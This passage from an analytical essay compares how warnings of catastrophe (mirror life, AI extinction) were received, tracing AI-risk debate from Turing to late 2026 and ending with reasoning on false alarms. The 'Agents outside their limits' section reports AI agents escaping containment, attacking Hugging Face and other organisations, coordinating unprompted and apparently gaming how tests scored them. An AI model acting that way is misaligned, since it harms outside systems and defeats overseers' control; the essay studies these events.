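One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell herself but gave it up. The others included immunologists, ecologists, two Nobel laureates and people who had long worked to prevent biological disasters. The group estimated that making a mirror bacterium would take at least ten years and a large investment. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe.

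*Wired* had already run an article in 2010 about mirror cells that might transform science or kill everyone, and hardly anything happened. By 2024 the technology had advanced, so people had more reason to worry. The later warning also came with a long argument that specialists could check. Most of the 38 people behind it would lose very little under a ban, but Adamala and a few others had to give something up. Their testimony deserves extra weight, like the engineer's warning in the earlier example about motives.

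The response was fast compared with the other cases. Scientists discussed the warning at conferences in Paris in June 2025 and Manchester that September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Several researchers who had once hoped to make a mirror cell said publicly that they would no longer try.

Critics have mostly objected to the proposed restrictions. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China whose laboratory is a leader in making mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a whole mirror organism is still a very distant prospect and that broad restrictions could hold back useful research. Mirror molecules might make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and they can't reproduce by themselves. The warning had also said that such work should continue. The disagreement is about how close to a complete organism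 research should be allowed to get. A limit just short of the organism would protect medical research but rely on people stopping at the last moment. An earlier limit would be safer if the danger is real, but it could needlessly block useful work if the danger isn't.

Others doubt the danger itself. They question whether a mirror bacterium could find enough food outside a laboratory, and whether immune defences would fail as badly as the report suggests, since some of them don't depend on handedness. The report considers these points and concludes that the organism might well survive anyway. Researchers can test parts of the argument, for example by studying how immune cells react to mirror molecules, but they can't do the decisive experiment without creating the bacterium they fear. Fermi and Szilard could look for neutrons without risking an explosion, but if everybody obeys the warning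 about mirror bacteria, a false alarm might never be discovered.

It therefore matters that the profession would give up only one distant project by complying, and could keep most of the benefits. If mirror bacteria had already been the basis of a large industry, the same 300-page report would probably have met much more resistance.

### Comparing the five cases

| Scenario | Who raised it | What could test it | Cost to the profession of acting | What happened |
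|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942–46 | Teller, an insider | Calculation, later measurements of nitrogen fusion | Almost nothing to check; the whole project if the danger had been real | Physicists investigated at once and refuted it |
| Asteroid impact, from 1980 | Physicists, geologists and astronomers | Craters, telescopes | None; it brought in money | Ridicule, then a search, which found no large asteroid on course to hit within a century |
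| Nuclear winter, from 1983 | Atmospheric scientists, who were outsiders to weapons policy | Climate models and large fires, but only in part | Little for climate scientists, much for the military | A political fight; the amount of soot is still in dispute |
| Grey goo, 1986–2006 | Drexler and Joy, outsiders to chemistry | No direct test, as nobody had built an assembler | Public support for a new field | The profession excluded it; the accident scenario now looks unlikely |
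| Mirror life, from 2024 | Biologists, some working towards it | Parts only; the full test would be too dangerous | One distant project, more if the limits are broad | Many researchers agreed to hold back; they dispute where the limits should be |

Insiders got their scenarios investigated fastest. Teller only had to walk into Bethe's office, and Adamala's group reached most of its field within a year. Joy, an outsider, became famous but didn't persuade nanotechnologists to study his scenario. Insiders weren't always taken seriously, however. Astronomers were laughed at, and the atmospheric scientists who warned of nuclear winter faced opposition from outside their field.

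The financial stakes match the outcomes a little better. The scenario that threatened a profession's money was received worst by that profession, and asteroid impacts were received well once they became a source of funding. But the quality of the evidence matches the outcomes almost as well. Scientists had found an impact crater in Mexico, while nobody had built the kind of assembler that grey goo would require, so a scientist who cared only about evidence would also have ranked asteroids above grey goo.

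Five selected cases can suggest such patterns but cannot prove them. Mirror life and grey goo, the most similar pair, differ in who raised the scenario, how burdensome a response would be and how plausible the mechanism is, so any of these differences could explain why mirror life was better received. All five cases are also famous. Historians are much less likely to have written about a scenario that a specialist quickly refuted, or one that everybody ignored and that never came true.

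## How the AI extinction scenario moved from the margins into politics

The biologists who warned about mirror life reached most of their field within a year. Governments held a summit about the risk that machines might take control from humanity only after people had been warning about it for more than 70 years. The core argument changed little in that time, but who made it, who funded work on it, and what the machines could do changed more.

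### Famous mathematicians, 1951–65

In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said that if a machine could think, it might think better than we do. He called this danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and expected it within a thousand years, if it came at all. In a lecture from about the same time, he said we should eventually expect machines to take control.

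Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), gave the warning its modern form in *Science* in 1960. He argued that a machine might pursue its purpose too fast for us to interfere, so we had better be sure we had given it the purpose we really wanted. Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program had learned to play draughts, published a refutation in the same journal a few months later, saying that a machine has no will and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's. Seymour made a similar objection in *Jacobin* 66 years later.

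In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described an "intelligence explosion". A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better one, which could do the same. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention we need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. He mostly favoured building one, and his article opens by claiming that human survival depends on doing so soon.

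Turing, Wiener and Good were as eminent as anyone who has warned about AI since, but hardly anyone started work on the problem. Researchers could have done little anyway, because nobody had a machine on which to test a method of control.

### Online forums and a small institute

Joy's 2000 essay included intelligent robots among its dangers, but for the next decade most of the detailed discussion took place online. Also in 2000, Yudkowsky, then 20 and self-taught, co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At first he wanted to build superhuman AI as fast as possible, but he changed his mind when he concluded that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be kind.

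Eliezer Yudkowsky and his readers worked out the argument that AI could cause human extinction on mailing lists and blogs, and from 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning that he founded. They no longer had to assume that a machine would rebel, because in 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any goal would give a machine a reason to preserve itself. This argument is now called instrumental convergence. A few rich technologists, such as Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave enough money to support a small staff.

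Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, who says that until quite recently most academics dismissed the AI safety community as "very fringe". The profession did examine the scenario once in this period, in 2009, when the main American association of AI researchers convened a panel under its president, Eric Horvitz. The panel's members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion but recommended research on making complex systems behave predictably. Horvitz signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

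### Bostrom's book and overpopulation on Mars

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Most of its arguments had already appeared in papers or on the forums, including his 2003 example of a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything into them. But the book was written by an Oxford philosopher and published by a university press, and famous people read it. Musk tweeted that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Stephen Hawking told the BBC that it could end the human race. Within months Musk had pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute.

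Neural networks had also become much better at recognising images, and Google had bought the AI company DeepMind. But none of these systems had behaved dangerously, so the messengers probably did more than any new evidence to attract the money.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known reply in March 2015. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies that the danger is far off and that people can deal with it later, not that it is impossible. Stuart Russell replied that, in Ng's analogy, the world was already spending huge sums to get to Mars without asking what people would breathe when they arrived.

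Ng's argument, which compared fear of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, also depended on a forecast, so it could become outdated. By the end of 2024, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, which is sooner than anyone expects Mars to be crowded.

Some people who found the warnings convincing went on to build the technology. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because they feared what others would do with powerful AI, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. By the time the scenario reached politics, several of the people warning about it ran AI companies.

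### One sentence in May 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Hinton left Google that May so he could speak freely. He said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, including more than 100 professors of AI and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement's introduction says that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might help.

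The list of signatures was a sensible remedy for pluralistic ignorance, because a researcher who expected colleagues to laugh could now read the names of hundreds who wouldn't. But such a list can also start an information cascade, since someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could sign next to someone who put it at 50.

Signing also committed nobody to anything, and no leading company had joined the six-month pause proposed two months earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the sentence on extinction but thought slowing down would have been pointless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. He compares studying the models of 2023 for dangerous behaviour to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models couldn't act coherently in the world.

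Governments reacted quickly. In November 2023 Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most advanced AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test such models.

### Effective accelerationism and the TESCREAL critique

Opponents also organised. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a name that plays on effective altruism, began online in 2022. One of its founders wrote as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. He and his followers argue that the growth of intelligence and energy use continues a tendency of the physical universe, and that people should speed up that growth. Even if this tendency exists, that is not a reason to welcome its results.

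The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had a better argument in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. AI will save lives, he wrote, so slowing it down will cost lives, and he called letting those people die a form of murder. The argument depends on numbers he didn't give. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a year's delay costs 6 million lives. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by

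6 million / 8 billion = 0.00075, or 0.075 percentage points.

For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, the extra year would have to remove only 1.5 per cent of that risk. Andreessen is right if the year would achieve nothing or let a more reckless developer catch up. Otherwise, his argument works only for people who already think the danger is tiny.

Andreessen's side did well in politics for a while. He backed Donald Trump in the 2024 election. In January 2025 Trump revoked President Joe Biden's order requiring developers to report safety tests to the government. In February Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

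Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres attacked accelerationists and pessimists together. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they traced the pursuit of human-level AI to seven overlapping movements whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that these movements share roots in early twentieth-century eugenics and a hope of utopia through technology, and that both the promise of paradise and the fear of extinction serve to justify a race to build AI.

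The TESCREAL grouping helps explain why people who seem to be opponents often know each other and agree that AI will transform everything, but it is less fair to individuals. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, two defenders of left-wing futurism, complained in 2023 that the acronym lumps together people with very different politics. Rejecting the extinction scenario because of its origins would also be the genetic fallacy. But Gebru and Torres make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on those origins. Engineers test a product against a description of what it is for, and nobody can write such a description for a system that is supposed to do everything. They conclude that companies should build narrower systems, and plenty of pessimists would agree.

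### Two rival accounts in 2025

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, the most developed alternative to the extinction scenario so far. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations will want to see a system work reliably on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. This would give people time to notice a system that misbehaves. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer ordinary protections, such as monitoring, audits and better computer security, to attempts to stop the technology from spreading.

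Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in September. They argue that engineers grow an AI's goals through training instead of writing them, and can't tell what goals they have produced until it is too late. They want an international ban on further progress towards superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes the same case more briefly. MIRI's researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds it this decade.

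The two accounts differ about where the danger would first appear. Slow adoption by organizations such as hospitals and banks is a real protection if the danger comes from systems that businesses have adopted, but it hardly matters if the danger comes from a system still inside the company that built it.

### Studies of the people who warn

As the scenario gained influence, social scientists began to study the people behind it. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined how the AI safety community produces and spreads knowledge through online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe a typical path in which a computer science student joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes career advice from people in the movement, and ends up at an AI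 company, still reading forum posts about safety. At each step the student meets people who share the same assumptions, and some members of the community go on to advise governments.

Prizes let a funder shape a debate without telling anyone what to think. In 2022 the Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could greatly change the fund's estimates about AI. Bates's essay, with its 1.6 per cent estimate, was an entry. The fund was inviting people to prove it wrong, but it also set the questions and chose what to reward. Entrants had to argue in the community's preferred form, a probability with reasons attached. Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, went bankrupt that November and the fund closed.

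Ahmed and her colleagues did not compare the community with others, so they can't show that it is unusual. Particle physicists also have mentors, preprints and prizes, and a student who spends ten years among them will probably come to share their assumptions. But physicists regularly get experimental results that could prove them wrong, and until recently people who worried about superintelligence got very few.

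Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were working at university institutes for studying existential risk when they criticised the field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field, combining transhumanism with the views that we should maximise total well-being and that the far future matters most. Someone with these values may consider failure to colonise space a catastrophe like extinction, and may accept a dangerous technology to avoid that failure. Most people don't hold these values, so Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to study extinction separately from any particular vision of utopia and to give the public more say.

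They also reported that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, for fear that funders connected with effective altruism would stop supporting them or their institutes. This is testimony from two people, and the paper did appear. But this kind of fear can keep people quiet even if no funder ever punishes anyone.

Researchers on extinction risk and researchers on present harms also rarely work together. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller looked at 6,442 papers from 12 AI conferences and found that more than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. Half would do so if the fields were the same size and people chose co-authors at random, but two branches of medicine might look just as separate. It is more worrying that about 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two fields, because this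 suggests that the two groups would nearly lose contact if a few people changed jobs.

#### The debate on insularity

Shared funding and personal ties hold the AI safety community together. Transformer counts more than $205 million in AI grants since January 2024 from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and discloses that Coefficient is also its main funder. METR grew out of an organisation whose founder had worked at OpenAI and was married to an adviser at Coefficient. Many researchers in the San Francisco area work together, live together and date each other. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared academics' suspicion of the community to what one feels about "someone who’s trying to recruit you to their religion."

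Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, compared research on AI scheming to work in the 1970s, when researchers who badly wanted apes to learn language read too much into a few striking signs. They feared that people who already expect AI to scheme may overinterpret its behaviour in the same way, particularly when the same small group writes most of the papers.

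To measure the field's standards, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie concludes that independent checking can't be common, because finding no examples in ten papers would be unlikely if the true rate were above 28 per cent. However, he coded the papers by himself, and a new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own results because replications come later. It would have been fairer to search for later studies that repeated the work, and to make the same count for ordinary AI papers.

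People in the community mostly defend its insularity as necessary for working quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. When Krueger asked safety researchers why they avoided the usual journals and conferences, they said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. The complaint about speed is reasonable, and most AI researchers now post papers online before review. But the researchers who said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to came close to admitting that the community is insular.

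A better defence is that few others would pay for the work. Federal agencies had little interest in funding it, so a few donors supported most of the field. Outsiders have since joined, and applications to one training programme for new safety researchers grew roughly twentyfold in three years. Insularity is also only one source of bias. A former OpenAI researcher said the company held claims about AI's benefits to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. A reader who discounts the community's papers because of who funds them should discount company research as well.

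### Agents outside their limits

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that governments' first steps were at least a year behind AI's progress. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he asked for mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research.

A month later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

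These incidents show a loss of containment. Agents attacked targets nobody had given them and cooperated on a large scale without being told to. The incidents are also a problem for part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because the agents took access to outside systems that nobody had decided to trust them with. They did this during tests, before any customer could have refused to adopt them. However, people investigated the breach and changed their procedures, much as they would after an air crash.

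The incidents don't show that AI can cause extinction, or that the agents wanted power for its own sake. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast assumes that neither the agents' training nor the world's defences improve much in the meantime. Even $500 billion would be only 0.5 per cent of the $100 trillion loss in the earlier decision-threshold example. Amodei also describes the swarm as a fanatically devoted collective, although some 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack.

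News reports sometimes got the facts wrong. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the attack as misbehaviour by an agent in a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face, which would have been much less serious.

### The call for a slower pace

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. On 12 September Amodei published his essay, which links to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of leading AI companies. He said he had changed his mind about slowing down because of the Hugging Face attack and because, since about the summer, AI had been helping to build its successors much faster.

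Dario Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India points out. Hinton, Bengio and other researchers published a joint paper on the dangers the same month.

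By 2026, the scenario had reached local television. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Brown (2026) told viewers in San Diego that people in the industry thought AI could exterminate humanity within the decade.

Some critics accepted that the danger might be real but objected to the person warning about it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But he noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and argued that Amodei, as its chief executive, should not decide how fast everyone goes. This objection is stronger than the marketing argument because it holds even if Amodei is sincere.

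#### The White House refuses

Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within days, telling journalists at his Irish resort that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). By 14 September he had pushed back against calls for regulation three times in three days, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). According to Garekar (2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*), Trump sees AI as a contest with China, and he and his allies consider the executives' fears overblown or self-serving.

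Trump feared that slowing down would let China win, but Chinese state media also criticized Amodei's proposal. The *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei had written that his plan would give companies time without sacrificing the American lead.

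Later in September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had questioned Amodei about his warnings at the White House and led the effort to rename AI "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*). The new name makes the debate harder to follow because Bostrom had used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that might kill everyone, and Trump now uses it for the whole industry.

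#### November and December

In November, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, also warned that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves, and said the next year would matter greatly. He was implicitly reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude's help. The proof was still unverified, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

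On 30 November, two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, the largest in history, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* he calls the delay very substantial, given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 per cent that day, but they were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise isn't evidence that investors liked the delay.

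*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones. Amodei asked Congress to make every company wait 60 to 90 days. The difference could mean that he thinks a longer wait is right but doesn't want Anthropic to be the only company waiting, or that he finds 90 days inconvenient.

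In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. He thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who has long worried about extinction, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it.

Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that we might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond our understanding. This goes further than the usual argument that the danger comes from giving AI the wrong goals. They suggest measuring intelligence partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and requiring proof of adequate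 safeguards at each threshold. They also say that the September pause brought a real competitive disadvantage.

Altman wrote that he loves technological acceleration but loves people more (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). Landymore thought this could have come from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, since Altman runs one of the companies that is moving too fast. Landymore was mocking who was discussing the scenario, whereas ten years earlier ITIF had given its mock prize to people for discussing it at all.

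### Evidence or standing

The scenario may have gained support because the evidence for it improved, or because the people who believed it became more influential. One test is whether opinion changed when the same people presented new evidence, or when new people presented the same evidence.

| Period | New evidence | New messengers | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–65 | None | Turing, Wiener, Good | Almost none |
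| 2014–15 | Better AI, but no dangerous behaviour | Bostrom, Hawking, Musk | Research grants |
| 2022–23 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Hinton, Bengio, heads of AI companies | A summit and testing institutes |
| 2024–25 | Much more capable models | Few | The American government turns against safety rules |
| July–August 2026 | Agents attack real targets | Few | Investigations |
| September–December 2026 | A further escape, new mathematical results | Coxon, Amodei, Altman, Wang | Delayed models, a voluntary accord, no official slowdown |

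Neither the prestige of the people warning about AI extinction nor the evidence for it fully explains when the scenario was taken seriously. Prestige alone achieved little in the 1950s and 1960s, but it was enough to attract funding in 2014. In 2024 and 2025, AI improved quickly, but this evidence alone did little to advance the scenario, and American policy moved away from it after an election.

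The collapse of FTX in November 2022 is a useful test of one version of the standing explanation, that the safety community's own money and prestige drove opinion. The community lost one of its largest funders and a good deal of its reputation. If that version were right, attention should have fallen, but the scenario reached its widest audience up to that point the following spring. The release of ChatGPT the same month as the collapse explains the rise better. Hinton, whose standing did not come from effective altruism, said that progress in AI had changed his mind.

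The order of events in 2026 helps separate some of the causes. Amodei asked for mandatory testing in June, so the July attack on a website by 700 agents can't have prompted that demand. He asked for a slower pace only in September, and the attack may well have contributed to this change, as he says it did. For the public, who raised the concern seems to have mattered more than the attack itself. The attack became known in July and METR's detailed report came out in August, but Alberto says safety concerns went mainstream with the resignation of one employee, Coxon, in September.

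But the order of events can't show that Coxon would have found the same audience without the attack. It also can't show whether readers who believed Amodei were deferring to his position or sensibly trusting a witness. His claim that AI is speeding up its own development rests largely on what happens inside his company and its rivals, which readers can't see for themselves. There were also other causes. The Business Times attributes the better prospects for safety laws partly to Democratic victories in the midterm elections and partly to public worries about security and the economy.

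Trump had the same evidence and heard the same messengers as everyone else, and still refused to slow down. But on 3 December his officials and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, each company is to hire an external auditor and announce controls to stop its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. These controls are a response to what the agents did in July, and someone could support them while thinking Coxon is wrong about extinction.

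## How past warnings and reassurances turned out

Many people who doubt Coxon's warning say that people have always predicted doom and it has never come. At a conference in late 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo gave this as her reason for not worrying about extinction by AI. She said that everything from trains to electricity had once looked like the end of the world to somebody.

Her two examples, railways and electric wires, are poor ones because no scientist seems to have argued that either technology could kill everyone. Victorian doctors wrote about "railway madness", which they blamed on speed and jolting, and people worried about violent passengers. New Yorkers feared electric shocks after a lineman died among the wires in 1889. There are better examples of failed warnings, so the argument is still worth testing properly.

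### Fifty failures and the next warning

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for predicting from a record like this. Suppose that some fixed share of warnings come true, and that before looking at the record we consider every share from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. If s of n past warnings came true, the probability that the next one will is

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability that the next warning will prove right as if the record contained one extra success and one extra failure. If 50 warnings have all failed, the probability for the next is 1/52, or about 1.9 per cent.

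So anyone who hears the fifty-first warning should expect it to fail too. But a 1.9 per cent chance of being right is well above the 0.1 per cent that justified the $10 billion precaution in the earlier decision-threshold example, though below the 10 per cent needed for the $1 trillion one. A sceptic who relies entirely on past failures would still have to support cheap precautions.

Laplace's starting assumption favours pessimists, since it gives every warning an even chance of coming true when there is no record at all. Another common assumption, which gives more weight to the possibility that almost none or almost all warnings come true, puts the next warning's chance at about 1 per cent after 50 failures. The rule also treats every warning as a separate test, but 50 books that wrongly predicted the same famine should count as closer to one failure than to 50.

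The choice of reference class matters much more. The sociologist Allan Mazur checked 31 public warnings about technology and health from 1948 to 1971 and judged 18 valid, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. The table applies Laplace's rule to his count and to three hypothetical counts.

| Cases that count as similar | Came true | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prophecies of the end of the world | 0 | 0.1% |
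| 50 warnings of technological catastrophe | 0 | 1.9% |
| 5 extinction scenarios that scientists worked out in detail | 0 | 14% |
| Mazur's 31 health warnings | 18 | 58% |

None of these classes fits AI well. Health warnings concern harm to some people rather than everyone, and most prophets proposed no mechanism. The 14 per cent comes mainly from the imaginary success, because five real cases are too few to outweigh it.

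Doctors also have to choose a comparison group when they interpret a test. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* explains that they compare a person picked at random with the general population, but if a patient has a distinctive rash and a high fever, they use other people with those symptoms, among whom the disease is far more common. Hundreds of AI agents have escaped a test and attacked a real website, a kind of warning sign that never appeared with railways. That is a good reason not to group AI with religious prophecies, but nobody has a narrower group with enough cases to calculate a rate.

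Critics also count some warnings as failures too soon. Hinton said in 2023 that machines smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043. OpenAI was reluctant to release GPT-2 mostly because of misinformation and similar misuse, so its caution wasn't a failed prediction of extinction. Only a nuclear war could prove the nuclear winter warning wrong. However, some campaigners have given critics grounds to accuse them of raising false alarms by demanding strict controls on models no more powerful than ones already in public use.

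### The anthropic shadow

No list of past warnings could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to write the list. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that for this reason the historical record leads people to underestimate any danger that could have killed all observers.

In one example, a volcanic super-eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 100 such planets, 50 would have no eruption, 5 would have an eruption with survivors, and 45 would have an eruption that killed everyone. People on the 55 planets where humanity survived would find a past eruption on only 5 of them, or one in 11, although the real chance of an eruption was 5.5 times as high.

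Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but objects that it leaves out important evidence: humanity's long survival. Suppose the chance of an eruption is either 50 per cent per period or one in 11, and we find one eruption in the past 11 periods. Humanity had about a 39 per cent chance of surviving all 11 periods if eruptions are rare, but only a 0.14 per cent chance if they are common, so survival favours rare eruptions by about 280 to 1. Among survivors, a record with one eruption is about four times as likely if eruptions are common, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Dividing 280 by about 4 gives odds of roughly 72 to 1 that eruptions are rare, the same as we would get by simply counting eruptions.

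Thomas also imagines a Martian studying the Earth's history. She would have existed whether or not humanity died out, so her evidence has no anthropic shadow. But she knows the same facts about eruptions as we do, so it would be odd if she had to reach a different conclusion. Thomas admits that some philosophers will disagree, because they think a person's own existence is further evidence about how many people there are. He also applies his reasoning to Tegmark and Bostrom's criticism of the collider safety argument, described earlier. If he is right, the Earth's long survival was better evidence of safety than they thought.

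Thomas's objection seems right, but it helps optimists only with old dangers. Our species is about 200,000 years old. If natural disasters had a 7 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone each year, the chance of lasting this long would be less than one in a million, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower. We have lived with nuclear weapons only since 1945. Even if they carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year, the chance of surviving 81 years would be

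0.99⁸¹ ≈ 44 per cent.

Our survival so far is strong evidence about the risk from volcanoes but hardly any about the risk from AI, because AI agents that can break into other organisations' computers are very new.

### Prevention that looks like a false alarm

A warning can also look mistaken because people acted on it. Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits, so in 2000 they might have treated "00" as 1900. Programmers worked on the problem for more than a decade, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Russian and American officers sat together in Colorado over the new year so that neither side would mistake a computer fault for a missile attack. Very little went wrong, and people have cited the Year 2000 bug as a false alarm ever since.

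Testers could confirm that the Y2K fault was real by setting a computer's clock forward and watching programs fail. A few programs also failed when 2000 arrived. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 women received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

It is unclear whether the Y2K bug could have brought down power grids and banks. Italy and South Korea started preparing late and spent comparatively little, yet had few serious problems. This suggests that the most alarming predictions were exaggerated, but doesn't prove it, because these countries also benefited from software that American companies had already repaired.

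The evidence for prevention is much better for the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, two years before governments agreed to limit the gases. Researchers then flew through the hole and found the least ozone where a reactive form of chlorine was most concentrated. After production of the gases fell, chlorine levels fell too, and the ozone layer began to recover. The damage started before governments acted and eased as the chlorine declined, which is hard to explain if there was never any danger.

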